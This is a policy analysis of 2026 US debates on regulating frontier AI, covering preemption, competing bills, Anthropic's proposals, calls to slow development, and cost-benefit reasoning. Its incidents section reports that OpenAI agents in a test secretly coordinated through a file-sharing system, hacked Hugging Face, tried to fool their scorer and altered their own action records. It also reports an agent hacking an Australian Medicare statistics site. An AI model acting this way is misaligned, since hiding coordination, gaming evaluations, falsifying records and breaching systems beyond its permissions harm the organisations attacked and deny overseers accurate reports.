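Bullock nevertheless judged the draft worse than no law, because of its preemption clause. No earlier federal statute preempts laws "specifically regulating" something, so courts would have to decide what the phrase covers. He expects them to look at a law's effect and not just its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court held that federal law overrode a California limit on meat sales because the limit in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law already governed. A judge could similarly find a state's child safety rules for chatbots preempted if a company could meet them only by retraining its model.

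Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have canceled a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. He worries even more about it blocking future state laws. As models become more dangerous, states may want stricter rules in 2027 or 2028, and they pass AI laws much more easily than Congress does. The three-year limit would help only if Congress let the preemption expire. He was willing to accept an exchange in which federal rules on transparency, audits and incidents replaced only the state rules on those subjects.

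The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, came close to that exchange. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. States could still enforce general laws, regulate how people use AI and protect children. Scott Peters, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, contrasted its uniform standards with "a fifty-state patchwork" in the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

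The bill also sorted developers partly by spending, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan had proposed. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to publish a framework and undergo a yearly compliance audit. A developer above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed organization to judge whether its precautions were adequate. Bullock now called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

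Although the July bill covered fewer subjects than the draft, its preemption had no end date or delayed start. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, large developers would have a year to publish their first federal framework, but states would lose their powers as soon as the bill became law. Khan had warned about this gap in June. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, asked Congress to keep state laws until the federal replacements were ready. The preemption clause blocks only "new" obligations, so California could argue that duties already in force should survive, although the sponsors name SB 53 as a target in their summary.

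The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page. The three proposals before Congress in December, including Trahan's revision of this bill, leave stronger state laws in force, so they would give companies a common minimum but not the single national rule that OpenAI asked for.

### The June 2026 restrictions

While Congress debated, the Trump administration intervened in two releases without any law written for AI models. On June 2, the president ordered agencies to set up voluntary reviews of up to 30 days before companies released powerful models. On June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled both models for everyone to make sure it complied.

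Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter did not explain the danger. The company believed officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The demonstration it saw of the technique found only a few minor, already known software flaws. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". The Commerce Department ended the directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert.

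On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the government had cleared. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary but did not want it to become the "long-term default". The first group had roughly 20 customers, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026).

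The Next Web, summarizing a Politico report, writes that executives at frontier companies considered this approach more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed. One called it "a de facto European-style licensing regime", although EU law does not require approval before release. Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association said there was "a real need for a formal process". Most of the complaints were anonymous because, according to a policy adviser, companies feared retaliation if they pushed the White House too hard. In public, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "very productive".

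Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser under Biden, called the restrictions "an almost complete moratorium on new releases", but they were brief. The directive against Anthropic lasted 18 days, and OpenAI announced a wide release within two weeks of its limited launch. Both periods were shorter than the 30-day review in the president's order, so the length of the wait cannot explain why executives were so unhappy. A company can schedule a launch around a 30-day review, but it can't plan for an order that removes a product from its customers the same evening, or for a list of approved buyers with no published criteria.

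The administration's framework did little to solve this at first. In early August, the administration announced that it had finished the document but did not release it, Fortune (2026) reports. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and suggested changes, so three of the largest developers knew more about the coming rules than their competitors did.

The July FRONTIER Act would have given companies more protection. To use the Act's emergency power, the Commerce Secretary would have to state the reasons for suspending a model and the conditions for lifting the order. A first order would last at most 45 days, and the developer could demand a hearing where the government would have to justify the order. The Secretary could still act without warning in an emergency, and the company usually could not challenge a first order in court until a final order replaced it.

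The bill would also have made this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But its threshold for a catastrophe is as high as the one in California's law. Officials who cited a different national security concern, such as keeping a hacking tool from foreign spies, might still have been able to use export controls, as they did in June.

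## Developers who ask for binding rules

In September 2025, Anthropic backed a California law that mostly requires disclosure. In June 2026, the same month it disabled two models to comply with the export control directive, it proposed a law that would let the government block dangerous releases. Since then, executives at rival companies and more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers have called for ways to slow AI development, but few of the companies have accepted limits themselves.

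### From transparency to mandatory testing

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it said that it preferred a federal law but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Congress acted. In December, Anthropic praised the law for letting developers choose how to carry out their safety measures and for sparing smaller companies.

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why he now wanted more regulation. He starts from a position close to a16z's, accepting that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, so their rules can be both burdensome and useless. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic expected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act against its developers' wishes, but the company did not know what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. Amodei thinks a law written then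 could easily have created pointless compliance work while missing the worst dangers.

He says Anthropic has had this problem with its own voluntary safety policy. If a company gives itself a fixed list of requirements for future models, he writes, the ones that matter very little are likely to take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. Such mistakes are harder to fix in a law than in a company's policy. The 95% is a rough illustration, but the concession comes from someone who wants regulation, and it supports the industry's complaint that badly chosen rules waste engineers' time.

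In 2025, Amodei proposed starting with transparency, with developers publishing their tests and reporting incidents so that lawmakers could later use that evidence to write narrower rules. By June 2026, he thought the evidence was available. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company summary with the same title as his essay, the company's Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

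That was strong evidence about cyberattacks, but Amodei also wanted to regulate other risks. He wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI might come soon too. The case for binding rules on those risks was weaker by the standard he had applied in 2024. The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed in July, then gave him much better evidence about models escaping control.

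He wants AI regulation to resemble the Federal Aviation Administration's regulation of aircraft. An aircraft has to pass technical tests before it carries passengers, and he thinks the government should be able to block or reverse the release of an AI model that fails similar tests. He thinks AI may eventually need stricter rules, more like those for nuclear materials, but does not want Congress to write them yet.

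### What Anthropic proposed

Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*. Most of the proposal goes further than California's law.

| Element | Anthropic's June proposal | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | More than 10^25 training operations, plus over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in total revenue |
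| Risks | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes, loss of control |
| Outside evaluation | At least one independent evaluator, starting within six months | None |
| Security | Protection for the whole development environment, with regular penetration tests | Developer publishes how it protects model weights |
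| Incident reports | 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Power to block a model | Yes, in one of several forms | None |

The evaluator would do more than the auditors in Illinois, who check whether a company keeps its own promises. It would have access to the developer's unredacted risk report and most capable models, and would publish its own view of how dangerous the models are. Anthropic admits that developers might shop around for lenient evaluators. It suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high.

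Anthropic was much less definite about blocking. It proposed that an agency could act if a developer skipped a required report, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. But it also said Congress could limit the agency by forbidding it to act on its own assessment of the risk, or by making it sue the developer instead of issuing an order. A law that followed the framework could therefore give the government either strong or weak power. Even the weak version would give it more power than OpenAI's blueprint from the same month, under which CAISI could recommend changes but not stop a release.

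Anthropic also said that Congress should not preempt state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as its proposal. Compliance would not protect a developer from lawsuits.

### The leaked bill

On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that the bill represented the June framework and called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Many safety advocates had welcomed the general idea but were furious about the text, which they compared with July's FRONTIER Act.

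Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft relied on outside evaluators. But as Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, it set no standards for evaluators and let them certify themselves. Bullock objected, as he had to the Illinois audits, that auditors would compete by being lenient. Anthropic had warned of this in its own framework and suggested standards and licenses, so the draft was clearly weaker on this point than the company's published position.

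The second dispute was over how the government could block a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft required the risk to be foreseeable and imminent, and to meet the same thresholds for casualties and damage as in California's law. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. Hashim adds that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

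Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model first and defend the order afterwards. That is safer if the model is dangerous, but Anthropic's version is safer if the government is wrong or acting in bad faith, which the company had reason to take seriously after June. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical hazards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that a mistake with frontier AI might be irreversible, so the model has to be taken down before the dispute begins.

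Critics also objected to the preemption clause. The draft would have overridden the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, much as the FRONTIER Act would. It also aimed to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim notes that under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. If the rules proved too weak, only Congress could strengthen them. This was hard to reconcile with Amodei's warning in June that fixed requirements become outdated. But Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

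Within days, Cimino conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough". He said Anthropic would revise it to leave states a role in setting standards for evaluators and in making sure a lab can shut down its models. He was also open to changing the damage thresholds, but he defended the use of courts.

Amodei went further on November 30. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that federal law should mainly be a floor, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that AI companies should stay liable when they fail to take reasonable care. *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a week later he said he had never read the October draft, which his staff had written because some congressional offices asked for it. He described the draft as less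 than a formal bill, which may be true, but the company had first responded by telling the press that Congress should act on it.

### Calls to slow down

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of competing AI companies published a joint statement. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to control the speed of automated AI research.

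More than 1,200 people signed within two days, and the total later reached 1,386. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Amodei among them, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a slowdown, not a pause. Signing therefore required little of them, but it is unusual for so many senior people at rival firms to agree that they may need outside help to restrain their own industry.

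On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked for an actual slowdown and gave two reasons. First, AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which had sharply accelerated progress since the summer. Second, the Hugging Face break-in had shown that a large group of AI agents could pursue a goal by attacking systems that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with similar flaws could take over much of the internet.

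He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Now he believed that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices from the inside.
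2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which would let others check whether a company keeps a promise to slow down but does not itself slow anything down. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed the same day to match the commitment. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay without making similar promises, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI went further on September 25, when it paused training of its most capable models. Three days later, it said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. On September 29, six technology companies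 signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump.

By then, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini had filed a proposed class action. The subscribers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of breaking antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown, Lau and colleagues report. They must show that the companies made an agreement, because competitors are allowed to reach the same decision separately. Anthropic could promise to admit evaluators without such an agreement, but a shared limit on the pace of development would probably require one.

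### Why rivals may want the same rule

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the companies' position to a standard problem in game theory, in which each player does what is best for itself and everyone ends up worse off. The table shows how this could work for two AI companies, using invented numbers that combine each company's profits with its interest in avoiding a disaster. Higher numbers are better.

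| | Company B slows down | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| Company A slows down | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| Company A races | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 5 by racing and only 3 by slowing down too. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by slowing down. A is better off racing in both cases, and so is B. They each end up with 1, although they could each have had 3.

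A law can change this by penalizing companies that race. Suppose the penalty is worth 3. If the other company slows down, racing now brings 2 instead of 5, while slowing down brings 3. If the other company races, racing brings −2, while slowing down brings 0. Both companies therefore slow down and get 3 each, and neither pays the penalty. A company that wants this result can sincerely support a law whose limits it would not adopt alone.

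The law works only if the companies expect to be caught breaking it. If a company has a 50% chance of being caught, its expected penalty falls to 1.5 and racing against a slower rival is worth 3.5, so it will race again. That is why Amodei put evaluators inside the companies first.

A private agreement would need similar checks and would also raise antitrust problems. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the companies from coordinating a pause. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, compares four ways to bring about a pause: public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor and a legal requirement. If the law required each developer to pause, they would not need to make a deal with one another.

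Anthropic's behavior fits this argument. In November, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. So the company was willing to slow down alone, but by much less than it wanted the law to require of everyone.

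The argument depends on what the companies want. A company whose executive thinks the danger is exaggerated may prefer a race to a joint slowdown, and a binding rule would then burden it without any benefit. The table also leaves out competitors beyond the law's reach, especially in China. The two companies are equals in the table, but a slowdown may suit a company that is ahead better than one that is trying to catch up.

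### Conviction or commercial advantage

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a critic of the industry, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous. But he notes that Anthropic was winning that race, and preparing to sell shares to the public, when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. His main objection is that the industry should not be allowed to police itself, however sincere its leaders are.

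In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top" and argues that a successful company with good safety practices pressures others to copy them, partly because the companies compete for the same employees. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A company could therefore make the same decisions out of conviction or ambition, and asking for regulation is not enough to show which one motivates it.

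In a December post summarized by the Chinese financial outlet 华尔街见闻 in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), Amodei said he had personally drafted alternatives to California's SB 1047 in 2024 and called the governor about the bill. He added that Anthropic had since pushed for laws stronger than SB 53 in five other states. Supporters can read this as years of effort for stricter rules. Critics replied that a private company was designing the laws that would govern it, and some accused him of trying to suppress open-weight models that threaten Anthropic's business.

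Rules that would improve safety but burden Anthropic are better evidence of its motives. A company that mainly wanted protection would support regulation in general but resist strict evaluators, a usable power to block its models and full liability for harm. The October draft fits that description on evaluators and blocking power, although fear of arbitrary government orders could also explain the court procedure. Anthropic has consistently refused to ask for immunity from liability, which is easier to explain by conviction than by self-interest.

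The voluntary delays are weaker evidence than they seem. Parekh, citing Reuters, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after it announced them. One morning's trading is a limited measure, but investors evidently did not see the delays as a serious loss. OpenAI's decision to withhold a finished model was probably more expensive, but it came during a month of embarrassing disclosures about its agents, when a release would also have carried commercial risks.

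The employees' statement is harder to explain as an attempt to benefit one company. A slowdown that preserved Anthropic's lead would hurt Meta, whose chief scientist also signed. The large developers might still share an interest in keeping newcomers out, but the signatories ask for tools to slow frontier research and do not propose licenses or fees that would exclude small companies.

The bills now before Congress are a harder test of Anthropic's motives. The SAFE AI Act's embedded evaluators and possible limits on capability growth are close to what Amodei says he wants, but Anthropic would not control the wording, and the limits would apply to its most valuable models. If the company lobbies for those provisions and accepts them even when it is no longer ahead, commercial advantage will be a poor explanation for its support. If it supports the bill in public but privately asks for more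 lenient evaluators and a weaker blocking power, the critics of the October draft will have been right.

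## The case that safety gains outweigh the costs

Safety groups and some legal scholars think the industry overstates the cost of frontier rules and existing laws require too little. On September 16, 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) joined 19 other organizations and five individuals in a letter to US Senate leaders. ARI (2026) and its co-signatories, among them Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute, want the government to set binding safety standards. They also want independent evaluations before a company uses a model internally or releases it, and a federal law that lets states set stricter rules.

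The signatories cite the summer's incidents with AI agents and complain that companies were not fully open about unreleased models that escaped control. They welcome the companies' promises to let outsiders see more of their work, but note that when such promises are voluntary, each company decides how much to show. The letter does not estimate what its proposals would cost or how many accidents they would prevent.

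In November 2025, ARI argued that California's SB 53 was too weak to serve as a national law. It said that nobody systematically checks whether companies keep their promises, so the state depends on journalists, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions to detect violations. A company could obey the law while stating in its framework that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks. SB 53 also would not require a company to act if it found such a risk in a model already on the market.

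A dispute in February 2026 showed how hard it is to enforce promises that companies write themselves. A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without extra safeguards against cyberattacks. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods, and that its tests and experts had found no such ability in this one. An outside auditor could have examined those tests, but would still have had to decide what OpenAI's wording meant.

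ARI and the industry could both be right about their main complaints. A law that lets developers choose their own precautions is cheap partly because it may change very little, and a law that changes more will usually cost more. Deciding whether the extra safety is worth the money requires a way to compare companies' annual costs with a disaster that may never happen.

### Weighing a yearly cost against a rare disaster

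Suppose a rule costs C dollars a year in total, and a disaster would cause a loss of L dollars. Without the rule, the chance of the disaster in any year is p, so the average yearly loss is p × L. If the rule cuts that chance by a fraction r, it saves r × p × L a year on average. It breaks even when the saving equals the cost:

p = C / (r × L)

A rule that costs $200 million a year and cuts the risk of a $100 billion disaster by 10% breaks even if the disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year. The average loss without the rule would then be $2 billion a year, and the rule would prevent a tenth of that, or $200 million. The next table shows how much the break-even chance depends on the size of the disaster and on how well the rule works.

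| Loss from one disaster | Break-even yearly chance if the rule cuts risk by 10% | If the rule cuts risk by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Over 100%, so it cannot break even | Over 100% |
| $10 billion | 20% | Over 100% |
| $100 billion | 2% | 20% |
| $1 trillion | 0.2% | 2% |

California's definition of a catastrophe starts at roughly $1 billion in losses. Even if a loss of that size were certain every year, a 10% reduction would save only $100 million, half the cost of a $200 million rule. Such a rule therefore has to be justified by much larger disasters, or by reducing several kinds of harm at once. A $10 million rule that worked equally well would break even if a $1 billion loss had a 10% chance of happening each year.

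All the numbers in this example are assumptions. C is the easiest to estimate because companies can count staff, tests and days of delay. L depends on which disaster one imagines, and estimates of p and r rest almost entirely on expert judgment. No AI model has yet caused a loss anywhere near $100 billion, but that is weak evidence that the risk is small, because even with a 2% yearly chance of disaster, four years would pass without one about 92% of the time.

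The formula also omits some considerations, not all of which favor regulation. Most people would pay more than the average loss to avoid an irreparable catastrophe, which lowers the break-even chance. But C should include whatever the public loses when a useful model is delayed. And r could be negative if, as a16z fears, paperwork about catastrophic risks leads developers to neglect routine safety problems.

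By the same arithmetic, a company might reject a precaution that would benefit everyone else. A developer that could pay at most $10 billion before going bankrupt would lose only that much in a $100 billion disaster, and other people would bear the rest. For the developer, the $200 million precaution breaks even at a 20% yearly chance of disaster instead of 2%. A rule may therefore be worth having even if a developer honestly reports that it costs more than it is worth to the company.

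### Whether looser rules make a country safer

Sacks and other opponents of approval systems would add another cost, the security a country loses when rivals overtake it. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, opposes this view, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He describes it as the belief that an extra month of speed helps national security more than any reduction in risk from oversight would. He thinks it depends on three assumptions: that a technological lead lasts, that rules slow developers enough to matter, and that arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment destroys.

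Abiri disputes the first assumption by citing a popular chatbot ranking in which the best US model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% to 1.7% between January 2024 and February 2025. The lead shrank even though US private investment in AI was more than ten times China's. The figures are nearly two years old, and a short lead can support either side, since a three-month wait for approval could erase a three-month lead. Abiri accepts that giving up oversight might be rational if a lead of even a year brought decisive advantages, but he doubts that it would.

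Abiri's evidence on the second assumption comes mostly from other industries. After Congress gave the US drug regulator more money and fixed deadlines, its median review time fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. A British program that lets financial firms test products under supervision cut the time to authorization by 40%. These cases show that a well-run approval system is faster than a badly run one, but AI developers in the US usually compare needing approval with not needing it. Abiri also cites a survey of investors who want regulatory clarity, which he presents as early evidence about AI rules, but the investors were talking about digital assets.

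China regulates its AI developers. Baidu had to hold back its finished ERNIE chatbot for about six months during a mandatory security assessment. Abiri says most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once the paperwork was standardized. He also concedes that bad rules are expensive. The Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks bore a disproportionate share.

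The third assumption matters most for the break-even calculation because it concerns p. Abiri argues that a country that races without safeguards raises its own risk of cyberattacks now, biological weapons later and eventually losing control of its AI systems. He says its rivals copy the technology within months and drop their own safeguards to keep up, which makes everyone less safe. This was mostly a forecast when he wrote it, but in the summer of 2026 AI agents from an American laboratory broke into an American company and an Australian government website, in incidents unrelated to any foreign rival.

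### The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents

The break-in at Hugging Face began with a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it uses in its public products and gave the agents some tasks that may have been impossible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used a file-sharing system as a secret message board. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack, which peaked between July 11 and July 13. They had already found a way to produce answers without solving the tasks. Most were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it, and some altered the records of their own actions.

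Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI contacted the company on July 17 as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

The Australian breach was smaller. On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent doing ordinary research on medical spending failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then hacked a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. It read parts of the site's internal files and created a small test file. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

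OpenAI had documented the breach by August 12, after searching through billions of past agent runs. It told the Australian agency on September 10 by emailing an address for tips from the public, and staff there did not notice the message until the next day. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for the unauthorized access and for its handling of the response.

Neither incident caused close to $1 billion in damage, so preventing them would not justify the cost of an expensive rule. They are more useful as evidence about which duties could reduce the chance of a worse incident.

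| Duty | Hugging Face | Medicare website |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report under SB 53 | Below the threshold, according to a state official; could only have revealed it | Probably below the threshold; could have shortened the delay before Australia knew |
| Yearly audit, as in Illinois from 2028 | Not yet in force; might have exposed weak monitoring in advance | The same |
| Testing before public release | Could not have prevented it, since it happened during a test | Would not have covered an internal agent |
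| Rules on internal use | SB 53 requires a plan and summaries; required isolation and live monitoring might have prevented it | The same, but the task needed some internet access |

SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois use the same definition of a reportable incident. Three of its four categories require actual harm, and the fourth covers models that deceive their developer. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) wrote in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that it was "far from clear" that these laws covered the Hugging Face break-in. The damage was limited, and nobody outside OpenAI then knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

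The falsified records, which outside investigators described on August 26, are much stronger evidence of deception. But on August 10, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services had already told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The legislature had made that threshold harder to meet through amendments that, according to a 2025 California Assembly committee analysis, limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm. The change spared developers very little work, since Arnold and Llerena note that a report requires little more than a date and a brief summary.

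A report on the July attack would have come too late to stop it, but reports of earlier incidents might have helped. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May and, in its own review, that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Agents also hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year, and Nolan (2026) writes that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. If the law had required reports of such events, an official could have asked in June whether OpenAI's test environment was secure, though the official would have had no power under SB 53 to stop the tests.

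Reporting deadlines would have made only a modest difference in Australia. OpenAI waited at least 29 days after documenting the breach to tell the agency. A 15-day limit could have cut two weeks from that delay, provided the law required the company to notify the victim as well as the company's home state. But almost eight weeks had already passed before OpenAI documented the breach, and no reporting deadline applies to an incident a company has not noticed. If OpenAI had caught the breach on the day it happened and reported it within 15 days, the warning would have come just before the main attack on Hugging Face began on July 8.

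Auditors look for weak controls before an accident, so they had a better chance of preventing the break-ins. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have required yearly outside audits. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that he believes it would have covered the Hugging Face incident. The bill would also have required a way to shut models down, but that would not have helped while OpenAI was unaware of the attack. An audit would have helped only if the auditor had examined the monitoring of internal tests and OpenAI had then fixed that monitoring. An Illinois auditor would examine it only if the company's framework made promises about it.

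The outside investigation in August shows why the scope of an audit matters. OpenAI invited two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, and gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts. They produced a detailed account of what the agents did, but they agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company had investigated the incident, Mission Local reports. An auditor with legal powers could have insisted on examining both. METR had already called on companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder.

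A duty to test models before release would not have helped with the Hugging Face attack, and it could have made matters worse, because the attack happened during the kind of dangerous-capability test that such a law would require. If developers have to do more of these tests, they will run powerful models with the safeguards off more often, so a testing rule needs to come with a containment rule.

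Rules on internal use most directly address the cause of both incidents. Under SB 53, large developers must send the state a summary of their internal risk assessments, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The summaries are confidential, and the state cannot demand better precautions in response. A stricter law could require companies to isolate dangerous tests from the internet and to monitor agents as they work. OpenAI strengthened both measures after the attack, which suggests it could have done so earlier.

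Such a law would still leave some risk. The agent in Australia was doing research that plausibly required the internet, so isolating it completely would have defeated the purpose. Researchers interviewed for Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also warn that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The two cases suggest r would be larger for a rule on internal security than for a reporting rule, but they cannot show how large.

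### Evidence from SB 53 so far

Opponents of regulation can fairly reply that no study has yet measured a frontier rule's effect on accidents. The worst accidents are too rare for any study to measure the effect. If a rule cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 1.8%, the average time between disasters would grow from 50 years to about 56, and nobody could detect that change within a lifetime. Researchers would have to check instead whether companies under stricter rules have fewer smaller incidents, which happen far more often.

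That requires consistent records, which do not exist yet. Most of what the public knows about the incidents of 2026 comes from companies that chose to disclose them, Hugging Face and journalists. If the number of known incidents rises next year, agents may be misbehaving more often, or companies may be hiding fewer incidents. A law with a strict reporting duty could appear to cause accidents because it brings them to light.

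SB 53 has publicly added almost nothing to this record. The state has not published a count of the reports it has received, and the best-known incident, the Hugging Face attack, did not meet the law's reporting threshold. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized summaries of incidents every year. A summary with few incidents would be hard to interpret, because a threshold that excludes the Hugging Face attack will exclude most events worth studying.

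This is a particular problem for a law meant mainly to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends the law as a first step but concludes that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

Better reporting could be worth its cost even if it never directly prevented an accident. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it cost $5 million a year and had a 1-in-20 chance each year of leading lawmakers to drop a useless rule that costs $200 million. It would then save $10 million a year on average, twice its cost. Companies that consider most safety rules wasteful should find this argument attractive.

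Arnold and Llerena suggest that officials could get more information cheaply if developers reported unexpected dangerous capabilities and security failures before anyone suffered harm. Only the most severe cases would need a rapid report, and the rest could wait for a periodic one. Officials could then investigate the cases that worried them. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, now wants a stronger SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In November, California released its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight, announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

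## How much compliance costs

The break-even calculation depends on what a rule costs, but most of the figures that companies and politicians quote come from studies of other kinds of AI, such as software in medical devices. The one detailed estimate for general-purpose models puts testing and paperwork at roughly €1 million per model, which is little for a developer that spends hundreds of millions building one. None of these estimates includes the cost of delay, which can be far larger.

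### An estimate for general-purpose models

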